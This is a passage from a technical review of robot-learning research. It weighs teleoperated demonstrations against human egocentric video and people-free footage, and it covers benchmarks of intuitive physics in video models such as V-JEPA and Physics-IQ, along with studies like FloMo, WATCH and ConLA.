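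Ai and colleagues also measured the transfer from cheap arms to industrial ones that Ren Zhiyi described at the July forum. They had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms but never on a pair of large industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of trials. Ten experienced teleoperators who had never folded a shirt with those arms succeeded in 80.6%. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, while the operators of the small arms had often tilted the gripper. This result weakens the argument that every new robot needs its own full set of demonstrations.

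Two of the team's experiments bear on the hours and variety of data. In the first, they ranked laundry demonstrations by quality and speed and trained on the top 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Adding the poorer recordings could normally make the policy worse, but when each recording was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept improving as the data grew. The labels let the policy learn from clumsy folds without later being prompted to reproduce them.

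In the second experiment, the team removed the 20% of the data with the greatest variety of tasks. On new short tasks, the resulting policy did significantly worse than one trained without a random 20%. Both policies were trained on the same amount of data, so the difference came from which recordings the team removed.

The "new" tasks may not be entirely new to π0.7. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in the human video and in data from other laboratories, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is so large that they can't be certain which tasks are truly unseen. π0.7 may be recombining parts of familiar tasks. That would still be very useful for a household robot, since most chores have parts in common with other chores.

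In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described another way to handle a new task, by showing it to the robot once. A person records a 3- to 12-second demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, and the model receives the recording as part of its input, much as a chatbot receives an example in a prompt. Without further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet.

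Five minutes of demonstrations and ten small adjustments to the model's parameters raised the average to 83%. Generalist says it had not built the test tasks into the pretraining data. In one case, the demonstrations showed how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, but the robot then received a dustpan instead. It scooped up the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The company could not find this use of a dustpan in its training data.

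According to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, Ted Xiao, who used to work on robot models at Google DeepMind, called this the best result so far on learning from a single demonstration and compared it to using GPT-3 for the first time. But the tasks are short, and the robot fails four times in ten, which is too often for real work. GEN-1.5 also needs a person to show it the task, whereas π0.7 did its new short tasks from an instruction alone.

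### Chatbots as robot controllers

General-purpose AI models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

Robots may still need robot data. Vedder, one of *π0.7*'s many authors, writes that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both egocentric video and teleoperated recordings. He credits this training for its ability to control robots zero-shot on basic tasks. He cites Robocurve rather than OpenAI, so this account of the training data is second-hand.

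If Vedder is right, human-collected robot data is now one part of what goes into a much larger model, as it was with π0.5. Measuring how much it contributes would require training the same model without it. The Artificial Analysis test can't measure that contribution, and because it was run in simulation, it also provides little evidence about handling real objects.

### More hours or more variety?

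There is strong evidence against relying on repetitive data, but in the experiments behind it, people also collected the more varied data, using handheld grippers or teleoperation. The results support sending operators to more places and giving them more tasks. They don't show that teleoperation has reached a limit.

Whether teleoperation takes too many hours depends on what the robot has to do. The imaginary household robot with a million pairs of action and object would need 83 million hours of one-minute demonstrations if nothing carried over. If 50 demonstrations in each of 32 settings are enough for every pair, the total falls to 27 million hours, even if the robot has to work in a million different kitchens. If five minutes per pair are enough, as in the GEN-1.5 tests, the total is only 83,000 hours. That figure leaves out the pretraining, which took half a million hours for GEN-1,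 and five minutes of demonstrations gave a success rate of 83% on short tasks.

So a shortage of hours of data no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle for tasks that somebody can list and demonstrate. It is still a strong practical reason not to collect all of the data by teleoperation, since the largest collections grew by doing without the robot.

None of these experiments measured how quickly the failure rate on new tasks falls as the number of training tasks grows, which is the important measurement for tasks that nobody has listed. Suppose a policy fails on 30% of new tasks, roughly like π0.7, and the goal is 1%. If the failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, engineers need 900 times as many training tasks. If the exponent is 0.3, they need about 84,000 times as many, which no plausible number of teleoperators could record.

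## Physics learned from scenes without people

No collection of demonstrations can include every task, but gravity and friction work the same way in every task. A robot that could already predict how objects fall, slide and spill might need fewer demonstrations of each new task. One proposal is to train robots to do this with footage of scenes without people, such as a glass rolling off a table, milk pouring into a bowl or a shelf bending under a row of books.

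In egocentric video, the hand often hides the object at the moment of contact, and many things move only because the wearer decided to move them. With nobody in the scene, no hand blocks the view, and a model doesn't have to work out which changes a person caused. These scenes also don't need an operator, since a camera can film a river or a conveyor belt unattended and a simulator can render as many clips as the available computing power allows. But simulated physics isn't always right. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) computed elastic collisions from formulas because objects in its simulator barely bounced.

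*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes both sides of the debate over whether a model can learn physics just by watching. Optimists argue that a model can't predict the next frame of a falling cup without some grasp of gravity, and that language models learned a great deal from the equally simple task of predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't push something to see what happens, so it has great difficulty telling causes from coincidences. This objection is stronger for scenes without people, because video of people at least shows somebody pushing the cup.

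### Filling in the missing parts of a video

The best-known evidence that a model can learn some physics by watching video comes from V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, V-JEPA receives a clip of up to three seconds with large blocks missing. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses them to estimate the lists for the missing parts. The correct lists come from a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, which receives the whole clip. Because V-JEPA predicts these lists rather than pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact ripples on a pond.

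Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested the trained model with a method from infant psychology. Babies tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, so psychologists show them possible and impossible versions of the same scene. In one version, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The team gave V-JEPA the first frames of such clips, had it predict the frames that followed, and measured its "surprise":

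surprise = ‖predicted code for the next frames − actual code for the next frames‖₁

The code is the list of numbers the encoder outputs, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The team averaged this error over each clip. V-JEPA got a pair right if the impossible clip had the higher average, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, two sets of simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel, a set of filmed ones. Untrained networks scored close to chance, and VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did only slightly better. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked which clip was impossible. Those language models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

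The results varied widely by type of event. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of the pairs testing whether an object stays up without support, against 58% for untrained networks. On gravity it scored 75%, against 55%. But it did not significantly beat untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. A robot gripper depends most on contact between solid objects. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model received too few frames per second, and that collisions may be rare in its training videos. If collisions are rare there, footage with many of them might help.

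V-JEPA's training videos came from three collections full of people: Kinetics (activities such as kayaking and ironing), Something-Something (short clips of actions such as throwing something) and HowTo100M (about 15 years' worth of tutorials, such as cooking lessons). When the team trained on one collection at a time, the tutorials gave the best results on IntPhys, and Something-Something gave almost chance-level ones. The amount of video doesn't explain the difference, because training on only 128 hours of tutorials gave scores over 70% on every property in the test, and Something-Something's 200,000 clips probably add up to more than 128 hours. The kind of video therefore seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't show whether clips of falling and pouring objects would work as well as the tutorials or as badly as the short clips.

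### A flaw in the test

The 98% score now looks too high. Each impossible clip in IntPhys joins the beginning of one rendering to the end of another. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that each rendering has its own faint noise, one or two gray levels out of 255, which changes at the join. A detector with no model of objects can pick out the impossible clip in nearly every pair by checking only for this change. The prediction error of the team's own video model also jumped at the join, in one case seconds before the screen fell and revealed that the object was missing.

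The team rebuilt the clips without the flaw. V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the model, had scored 95% on the original clips, but no model in their tests got above 70.8% on the new ones. V-JEPA 2.1 probably got its high score partly by detecting edits. The comparison between training collections used the flawed clips too, so it is less reliable than it seemed.

GRASP and InfLevel don't share this history, but scores on them were modest from the start. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP when every property is tested with the same settings. Garrido and colleagues had chosen the best number of input frames for each property, though they found that using a fixed number made little difference.

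Meta had already released a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 rendered clips show more realistic scenes in which an object goes out of view for a while, sometimes because the camera turns away. The models that had done well on the first test did little better than guessing on this one.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
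| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not listed | 96.4% |

Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. More than a year later, Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that every model they tested still scored near chance on IntPhys 2 when they used prediction error as the measure.

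One reason may be that prediction error doesn't track whether an event is physically possible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In half of the clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is impossible only over the hole, so a model that understood the scene should have had a higher error for stopping than for falling only there. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases. An error threshold for classifying clips as impossible wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

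Video models may contain more knowledge of physics than their prediction error reflects. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal numbers to separate possible events from impossible ones. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the best probe on V-JEPA 2 was right on 78% of the IntPhys 2 scenes it was tested on. A robot policy built on a video model also learns to use the model's internal numbers, so it might draw on knowledge that the prediction error doesn't reflect.

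### Laws or remembered examples?

A model could pass many of these tests by remembering similar scenes instead of learning a rule that covers new ones. Kang, Yue and colleagues examined this possibility in *How far is video generation from world model* (2024) by training video generators on footage of simulated balls. The footage contained no people, and the team could make as much of it as they wanted. The generators did well on motion within the range of the training clips. Outside that range, according to the summary in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), they imitated the nearest training example, and larger models and data sets did not fix the problem.

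Suppose the training clips show balls rolling at 1 to 4 metres per second, and the test clip starts with a ball rolling at 6. A model that had learned the rule for steady motion would keep the ball at 6, while one that copies the nearest example would slow it to about 4.

The large public video generators are harder to test for the same behaviour because their output is often too poor to measure. In *PhysWeep* (2026), only one of 110 clips of a pendulum swinging at an unusual rate was good enough to analyse. Generated objects may also fall too slowly. *The Latent Clock* (2026) cites a study whose title includes the claim that video models "suffer sub-Earth gravity".

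Remembered examples might be enough for a household robot, since most of the cups it knocks over will fall from ordinary tables. If simulators can cover the range of ordinary heights, weights and speeds densely enough, the robot may rarely face a case outside it. But the robot would still need varied training data, and simulation makes that variety easier to provide only if the simulated physics is accurate.

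### Predicting real experiments

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, uses real footage instead. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, or a kettlebell dropping onto a pillow. A video generator receives a description and the opening of the scene, either three seconds of video or a single frame, and must produce the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match. The team filmed every experiment twice, and a generator would score 100 if it matched the first take as well as the second take does.

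In January 2025, the best generator scored 29.5. How realistic a generator's videos looked had no relation to its score.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later found problems in more than half of the test scenes. In one, a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck, but neither the description nor the single starting frame shows how fast the ball is going. One generator made the ball stop before it reached the duck, which was a reasonable prediction. The team corrected the descriptions, removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos and changed the scoring so that each scene counts equally. They then tested six generators.

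| Generator | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

On the original test, the best score in this table is only about six points higher than in January 2025. A single run of Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, but the same product scored only 12.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions alone roughly doubled that score, largely because they stopped the generator from moving the camera. The test therefore measures both how well a generator follows instructions and how well it predicts physics. It also penalises plausible outcomes that differ from the filmed one, so a score of 35 doesn't mean a model has learned about a third of physics.

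One of the failures suggests a drawback of training on video full of people. Given a picture of a rubber duck on a table and a description that mentioned nothing else happening, Wan 2.2 generated a hand that reached in and touched the duck. This is only one example, but a model trained mostly on videos of people may generate them even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Human viewers also reported at least one physical glitch in 8,745 (91%) of the 9,569 clips from five video generators described in *VeriPhy* (2026). The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators have learned regularities, such as that objects usually fall, but do not strictly enforce physical laws. It describes whether passive video can ever be enough as an open question.

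### Generated videos of robots

The tests so far mostly involve objects moving by themselves. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) introduced RBench, which instead tests how well video generators show robots at work. It covers five kinds of task and four kinds of robot body, and its rankings agree closely with human judgements (a correlation of 0.96). All 25 generators tested needed significant improvement. In typical failures, a robot arm floats in the air, misses the object or skips an important step. Further training on four million robot clips gave consistent gains.

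Researchers at Alibaba blame such failures partly on training with general video, which they say contains too little information about friction, collisions and how weight is distributed (*ABot-PhysWorld*, 2026). They trained a general video generator on about three million clips of robots handling objects, then trained it to favor possible events over impossible ones. For the second step, the generator produced several versions of a scene, one AI model wrote a checklist (does the gripper pass through the apple?), and another used the checklist to pick the best and worst versions.

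| Generator | Score on robot scenes, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 0.763 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.835 |
| Wan 2.1, the starting point | 0.839 |
| After training on robot clips | 0.879 |
| After learning to prefer possible events | 0.931 |

The robot clips raised the score by 0.04, and the preference training that followed raised it by 0.05 without new footage. So a generator's physics can improve without more video, and the video that helped here showed robots, not falling objects. These are the developers' own results, and better-looking predictions don't necessarily make a robot perform better. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025) notes that robots often handle objects inaccurately when they directly copy the motion in a generated video.

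### What a sliding block doesn't reveal

Some of what a robot needs to know is missing from silent video of any kind. Suppose a block slides across a table at 2 metres per second and stops after 1 metre. Its starting speed and stopping distance are easy to measure in the video, and they give its deceleration:

a = v² / 2d = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m/s²

Friction is the only horizontal force on the block. It equals the friction coefficient μ times the block's weight, mg, and it also equals mass times deceleration:

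μmg = ma, so μ = a/g = 2/9.8 ≈ 0.2

The mass m cancels out, so a 0.2 kg block and a 2 kg block would slide in exactly the same way. A model can therefore learn to predict the slide perfectly without inferring the block's mass.

Now a robot has to pick up the block with two fingers. Suppose the friction coefficient between finger and block is 0.5. If each finger presses with a force N, friction can hold up 0.5N per finger. The two together must support the block's weight:

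2 × 0.5 × N ≥ mg

Each finger must press with about 2 newtons to hold the light block and about 20 to hold the heavy one. A robot that presses with 2 newtons will drop the heavy block, and one that presses with 20 may crush the light one if it is a hollow carton. The video also doesn't show the friction coefficient of 0.5, because in it the block touches the table rather than the robot's fingers.

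More silent video doesn't remove this limit, because if every mass and every force in a scene were ten times larger, everything would move exactly as before. When two blocks collide, their changes in speed show how many times heavier one is than the other, but not how much either weighs in kilograms. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* similarly notes that video can leave the absolute values of momentum and kinetic energy undetermined.

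A block that looks like steel is probably heavy, but a model has to learn how appearance relates to force from some source other than silent video. Recordings of a robot lifting objects can provide this information if they include motor effort. A modest amount of robot data might therefore set the scale of the masses and forces in physics that the model learned from a great deal of video.

Sound is another possible clue to an object's properties. In a test by Villar-Corrales and colleagues using simulated clips, people matched the sound of an event to the video with the right material 97% of the time and the right size 90% of the time. The best models scored 58.5% for material and 65.8% for size. A microphone therefore records useful information about objects, but current models extract little of it.

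### The missing robot experiment

No published study appears to have pretrained a real robot's policy on footage without people and compared it with the same policy pretrained on human video.

Developers of world models for robots have mostly used video of people instead. *DreamDojo* was trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, which its developers call by far the largest video collection used to pretrain a world model. V-JEPA 2 can plan a robot's movements after further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, but this result doesn't show what scenes without people would contribute.

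A fair comparison would use three copies of the same model. Researchers would pretrain one on human video, another on the same number of hours of video without people, and the third on neither, then train all three on the same robot demonstrations. The results would depend on the test tasks. Footage of falling and pouring objects might help a robot predict whether a cup will tip over or how far a box will slide. It is less likely to help with folding a towel, since video without people wouldn't show how that is done.

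## Comparisons of robot training with and without human video

Several groups have compared robot training with and without human video, a kind of comparison that is missing for footage without people. Some found a very large gain and others almost none. Much depends on how the researchers make up for the lack of motor commands in the video.

### Making up for the missing actions

The most direct method treats a person's hand as if it were a gripper. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, filmed people with a head-mounted iPhone and two small wrist cameras. Software tracked the head's movement and located 17 points on each hand in three dimensions, then combined the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger into one position and orientation, like those of a gripper. The action label for each moment is where this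 imaginary gripper goes next, relative to where it is now. Roboticists call this conversion retargeting. The software could not reliably estimate how far a hand was open while it held something, so the policy had to learn from robot data alone when to close its gripper.

Retargeting also leaves a visual mismatch, since the robot's cameras will show robot arms instead of human ones. Some laboratories therefore use software to erase the human arm from the video, fill in the background and draw a robot arm with its gripper where the hand was. Kareer and colleagues skipped this step because they think such hand-built alignment limits the range of tasks a system can learn.

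Latent actions don't require hand tracking at all. Dai, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ConLA*, credit an earlier method called LAPA with introducing them to the training of VLAs. The training loop works like this:

1. Take two frames from a video, a short time apart.
2. An encoder receives both frames and outputs a list of numbers that describes the change between them.
3. Replace this list with the most similar entry in a small learned codebook. That entry is the latent action.
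4. A decoder receives the first frame and the latent action, and predicts the second frame.
5. Adjust the encoder, decoder and codebook to reduce ‖predicted second frame − actual second frame‖², then repeat with another pair.

The encoder acts as an inverse dynamics model and the decoder as a forward dynamics model, but both are trained without action labels. Since the decoder already has the first frame, the latent action only needs to encode what changed. The small codebook is meant to limit how much else it can encode.

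After this loop, the encoder labels all the video with latent actions. A vision-language model learns to predict these actions from the current image and an instruction. Engineers then replace the part of the model that outputs latent actions with one that outputs motor commands, and train it on a small set of robot demonstrations.

Other researchers have the model predict how points in the scene will move. A corner of a towel follows much the same path whether a hand or a gripper lifts it. Collins, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *FLOMO*, place 4,096 points on the first frame of a clip, and tracking software follows them in three dimensions for 16 frames. The target for each point is its total displacement,

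F_i = p_i − p_0,

where p_0 is its position in the first frame and p_i its position in frame i. The three components of the displacement become the red, green and blue of a picture, so a pretrained video generator can learn to predict motion as if it were ordinary video. The model, FloMo, learns from robot recordings to output motor commands along with the motion.

### Recovering depth from flat pictures

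Goldberg objects that nobody can recover precise 3D motion from 2D video. The difficulty comes from the geometry of a camera. When something moves sideways,

shift in pixels = f × distance moved / distance from the camera,

where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a hand that moves 5 cm at a distance of half a metre shifts by 100 pixels. So does a hand that moves 10 cm at a distance of one metre. Software can resolve the ambiguity by assuming a typical hand size, but if the wearer's hand is 5% larger than that, a hand 50 cm away will seem about 2.4 cm too close.

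Real errors are about this large. On three test sets, the hand tracker that Kareer and colleagues used misplaced the points on the hand by 25 to 49 mm on average. When they shifted and rotated the whole estimated hand to fit the true one, the error fell to 6–9 mm, so most of it was in the hand's position and orientation rather than its shape. Training on relative movements cancels any part of that error that stays constant. The remaining error may not matter for putting a spice bottle on a rack, but it would for pushing a plug into a socket.

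So Goldberg is right about precision, but the objection applies more to some methods than others. Retargeting and robot editing need 3D hand positions, and FloMo needs 3D paths, which its tracking software estimates from ordinary video. Methods that use latent actions or 2D point tracks need neither, but they rely on the robot demonstrations to link changes in the picture to movements in space.

Without 3D information, latent actions learned from a single camera mostly describe changes in the flat image and often miss the true motion, according to *LAWM-3D* (Yang, Zhange and colleagues, 2026). Adding more cameras alone didn't solve this, partly because the latent action could still carry the appearance of the next frame. As part of their fix, the team made the decoder predict the next frame's depth, which the encoder never receives. Their world model then scored 0.350 for predicting the path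 of a movement, against 0.322 for DreamDojo. This modest gain was in video prediction and doesn't measure robot performance.

### New motions from 81 hours of video

In the most striking comparison, Collins and colleagues trained FloMo on about 81 hours of public egocentric video, less than an hour of their own human video and about 14 hours of robot recordings. They tested it on pushing a cabinet door shut, pulling a hanging string to a mark and putting a highlighter in a bowl. The human video included people closing cabinets, pulling string and putting pens in bowls, but a text search of the robot data found no mention of cabinets, strings or markers.

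The robot succeeded in 60% of trials when trained with the human video and 7% when trained without it. The 7% figure comes from five trials per task, so chance could have affected it. The 95% confidence intervals below show the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result.

| Task | With human video | 95% range | Without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cabinet | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
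| Pull string | 7 of 10 | 35–93% | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |
| Highlighter in bowl | 5 of 10 | 19–81% | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| All three | 18 of 30 | 41–77% | 1 of 15 | 0–32% |

The results for any single task are nearly useless as evidence, because a policy that closes the cabinet 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in 13. Pooling the tasks gives much stronger evidence. If the human video made no difference, a result favouring it this strongly would occur by chance only about once in 1,800 experiments. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, with a plausible range of about 24 to 70 percentage points. This range does not account for differences between training runs or the choice of tasks.

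When trained without human video, the robot grasped the string in four of five trials but pulled it to the mark only once. It touched the cabinet door twice and never closed it. The robot apparently learned to reach and grasp from the robot data, and learned what to do next from the human video.

Human video did not help every model this much. Collins and colleagues trained a version of FloMo on the same data to predict ordinary video instead of motion, and it succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, no better than the version trained without human video. DreamZero, a world action model whose developers report gains from minutes of human video, succeeded in 6 of 30. The team ran these comparison models itself, so independent tests would be useful.

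These tasks appeared in the human video but not in the robot data. The result suggests that operators don't have to demonstrate every motion if there is video of a person doing something similar. It may not extend to motions that appear in neither source.

### Varied robot data first

A Physical Intelligence study by Kareer and colleagues, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, tested the effect of adding human video when training π0.5 on new tasks. For each task, the researchers filmed three to five hours of people demonstrating something missing from the robot data. They trained one version of the model on equal parts of this video and robot recordings of the most similar task, and compared it with a version trained on the robot recordings alone.

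| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two figures in each column are success rates. The others are the share of objects or eggs that ended up in the right place. Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials.

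The team then repeated the comparison with models trained on less varied robot data. One started from a vision-language model with no robot pretraining. Others had been trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the task and scene combinations that the company had recorded on the same kinds of robot. A final version had also been trained on data from other kinds of robot.

Adding human video didn't help when the policy had no robot pretraining, or pretraining with only a quarter of the full variety. On the dresser task, it didn't help even at 50% of the variety, and may have made performance worse. Clear gains appeared at 75% and above, and were largest after pretraining on many robot bodies. The pattern is clearest in egg sorting, where more varied pretraining soon stopped improving the policy trained only on robot data but kept increasing the gain from adding human video.

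Kareer and colleagues found that the model represented human and robot recordings of the same task in separate regions of its internal space after little pretraining, but in overlapping regions after varied pretraining. They suggest that this overlap explains the benefit of human video, because it could let the model apply what it learned from human hands to a gripper. The overlap and the benefit increased together, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

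This suggests that human video helps mainly companies that already own a large and varied collection of robot data, which would make teleoperation hard to avoid. However, the threshold may be specific to this training recipe. The team added tens of hours of human video at the end of training and didn't test what would happen if a model saw much more of it from the start. FloMo benefited with only 14 hours of robot data, although it began as a video generator that had already been trained on a huge amount of video. Generalist AI pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, although its wearable devices may measure movement better than a head camera does. Some kind of varied pretraining does seem necessary, but there is much less evidence that it has to come from teleoperation.

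Human video seems to improve a robot's decisions more than its movements, so teleoperation may be harder to replace for fine control. Kareer and colleagues sorted failures into wrong decisions, such as putting a hair clip in the wrong place, and clumsy execution, such as a missed grasp. On the spice rack, human video cut wrong decisions from 39% to 6% of trials, but clumsy execution only from 29% to 23%. On the dresser, wrong decisions fell from 62% to 23% while clumsy execution rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because more trials got far enough for execution to fail. In egg sorting, however, most of the improvement was in execution.

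They also compared human video with similar amounts of data from the robot itself. The two were about equally useful for the egg and dresser tasks, but robot data was clearly better for clearing the table. On that task, human video helped in much the same way as 7.45 hours of demonstrations from a different robot arm.

### Human and robot data for the same money

An hour of human video costs much less than an hour of teleoperation, so comparing equal hours of each is not the fairest test for a company with a budget. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by cost.

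The WATCH method pairs recordings of two people doing the same task with similar movements, such as washing dishes in different kitchens. The model receives the first person's video and hand movements, plus one frame from the second video. It has to predict the second person's hand movements and the next frames. The first kitchen's appearance doesn't help with this, so the model has to rely on the movement the two recordings share. It trains on demonstrations from the target robot only after this stage.

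The main test used a simulated humanoid that also received a human demonstration of each task as part of its input. Success averaged 40.9% without the human video stage. It rose to 51.2% when the model learned to predict each human video from its own first frame, and to 68.3% with WATCH's pairs, which match recordings by movement. Pairing recordings of the same task at random gave only 38.8%, so the same human video can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how it is paired.

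For the cost comparison, Park and colleagues applied the method to robot recordings instead. They assumed that an hour of robot recordings costs eight times as much as an hour of human video, based on reports that people record demonstrations about 5 to 10 times faster with their own hands than by teleoperation. On tasks with changed objects and appearance, the full human collection led to 72.5% success, compared with 49.0% for the largest robot collection, which cost about twice as much.

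At eight times the price per hour, twice the budget buys only a quarter as many hours of robot data. With a quarter of the human data, success on these tasks was also only about 44%. Hour for hour, robot data therefore did about as well as human video or slightly better, and the advantage of human video came from its lower price. Even if robot data cost only four times as much, so that the two full collections cost about the same, human video would still be far ahead. The speed reports also leave out the price of the robots.

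However, the test favored human video, because the policy had to follow a human demonstration and the robot recordings came from different robots than the one in the test. A small trial on a physical humanoid did give the same ranking. The robot grasped an unfamiliar toy in four of ten trials after training with WATCH, in two after ordinary training on human video, and in none without human video.

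### Video with no hand positions

WATCH and π0.5 both require a record of how the hands moved, which most internet video doesn't include. Methods that use latent actions don't require one. Dai and colleagues tested two of these methods, LAPA and their own variant, ConLA. The human video came from Something-Something, the collection of short clips from which V-JEPA learned almost nothing about physics, and the robot video came from BridgeData V2, with the actions removed. Both methods then received the same 100 simulated demonstrations.

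| Video used for pretraining | LAPA | ConLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Robot video without actions | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| Human video | 52.1% | 64.6% |

Human video raised LAPA's success rate by about 18 points, but using more of it added almost nothing. LAPA succeeded in 50.0% of trials with a tenth of the clips and 52.1% with all of them, a difference of two successes in 96 trials. The same increase in data raised ConLA's success rate from 58.3% to 64.6%.

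Dai and colleagues blame a shortcut in the training loop. The encoder receives the second frame, so the easiest way to help the decoder may be to put a rough copy of that frame into the latent action. This lowers the prediction error, but the latent action then describes a picture instead of a movement. Human video makes the problem worse because the camera, lighting and background vary more.

ConLA splits the encoder's output into two halves. Training pushes the first half to be similar for all clips of the same kind of action, such as picking something up. It pushes the second half to stay the same when a pair of frames is reversed. Reversal changes the motion but not the objects, so the second half encodes the objects' appearance rather than their motion. Only the first half becomes the latent action.

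However, the method relies on labels from people, who sorted the clips into 174 kinds of action. These labels accounted for about half of ConLA's advantage over LAPA, and most internet video does not have them.

Dai and colleagues emphasise that ConLA with human video beat a model pretrained on robot recordings with their real actions, 64.6% to 63.5%. The difference is one success in 96 trials, so it is safer to call the result a tie. A tie is still impressive for clips without motor commands, though there were nearly four times as many human clips as robot recordings. On a real arm, ConLA with human video averaged 48.2%, compared with 32.3% for LAPA and 15.3% for a model without pretraining.

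Tracking points in two dimensions requires neither hand positions nor action labels. *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict future images, the paths of 625 points and whether each point would be hidden from view. The model was pretrained on robot video without action labels, then trained on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks on a small real arm. It succeeded in 23 of 40 trials (57.5%), compared with 4 of 40 (10.0%) without the video.

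This probably overstates the video's value, because a large model trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations is a weak baseline. ACT, an older imitation method, reached 40% on the same tasks. The pretraining video also came from teleoperated robots, so using it still requires teleoperation. The result does show that such recordings contain useful information besides the motor commands.

A simulated test is more relevant to the case against teleoperation, because Guan and colleagues also tried 10,000 general web videos.

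| Demonstrations per task | No video | Robot video | General web video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.9% | 64.2% | 48.5% |
| 25 | 31.6% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 66.1% | 96.4% | 95.1% |

A model trained with web video and 25 demonstrations per task did better than one trained with 50 demonstrations per task and no web video. In this test, at least, video that wasn't made for robots replaced more than half of the demonstrations, though the model still received examples of every task.

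Even after pretraining, the real arm inserted a peg in only one of ten trials. Guan and colleagues think such precise work needs 3D geometry or a sense of touch, which is consistent with Goldberg's objection.

### Motion or appearance

Human video might help a robot just because it shows many objects and rooms, in which case photographs could work as well. A simple test is to shuffle the frames of each clip, which keeps the images but destroys the motion.

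Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*. They trained a small network to name the action in clips from Something-Something, then adapted it with robot demonstrations. During a task, the system built on this network gives written information about the situation to a world action model that receives no further training. In a simulated benchmark, the robot succeeded in 94.00% of trials when the network had learned from ordered clips, 92.94% when it had learned from shuffled clips, and 92.80% when it had learned without human video. The world action model alone succeeded in 92.93%.

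Shuffled video therefore gave almost no benefit, which suggests that the motion was the useful part. But the whole effect is only about one percentage point, on tasks the robot already did well. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 8,500 trials of each version. The same experiment would be more convincing on tasks where the robot usually fails.

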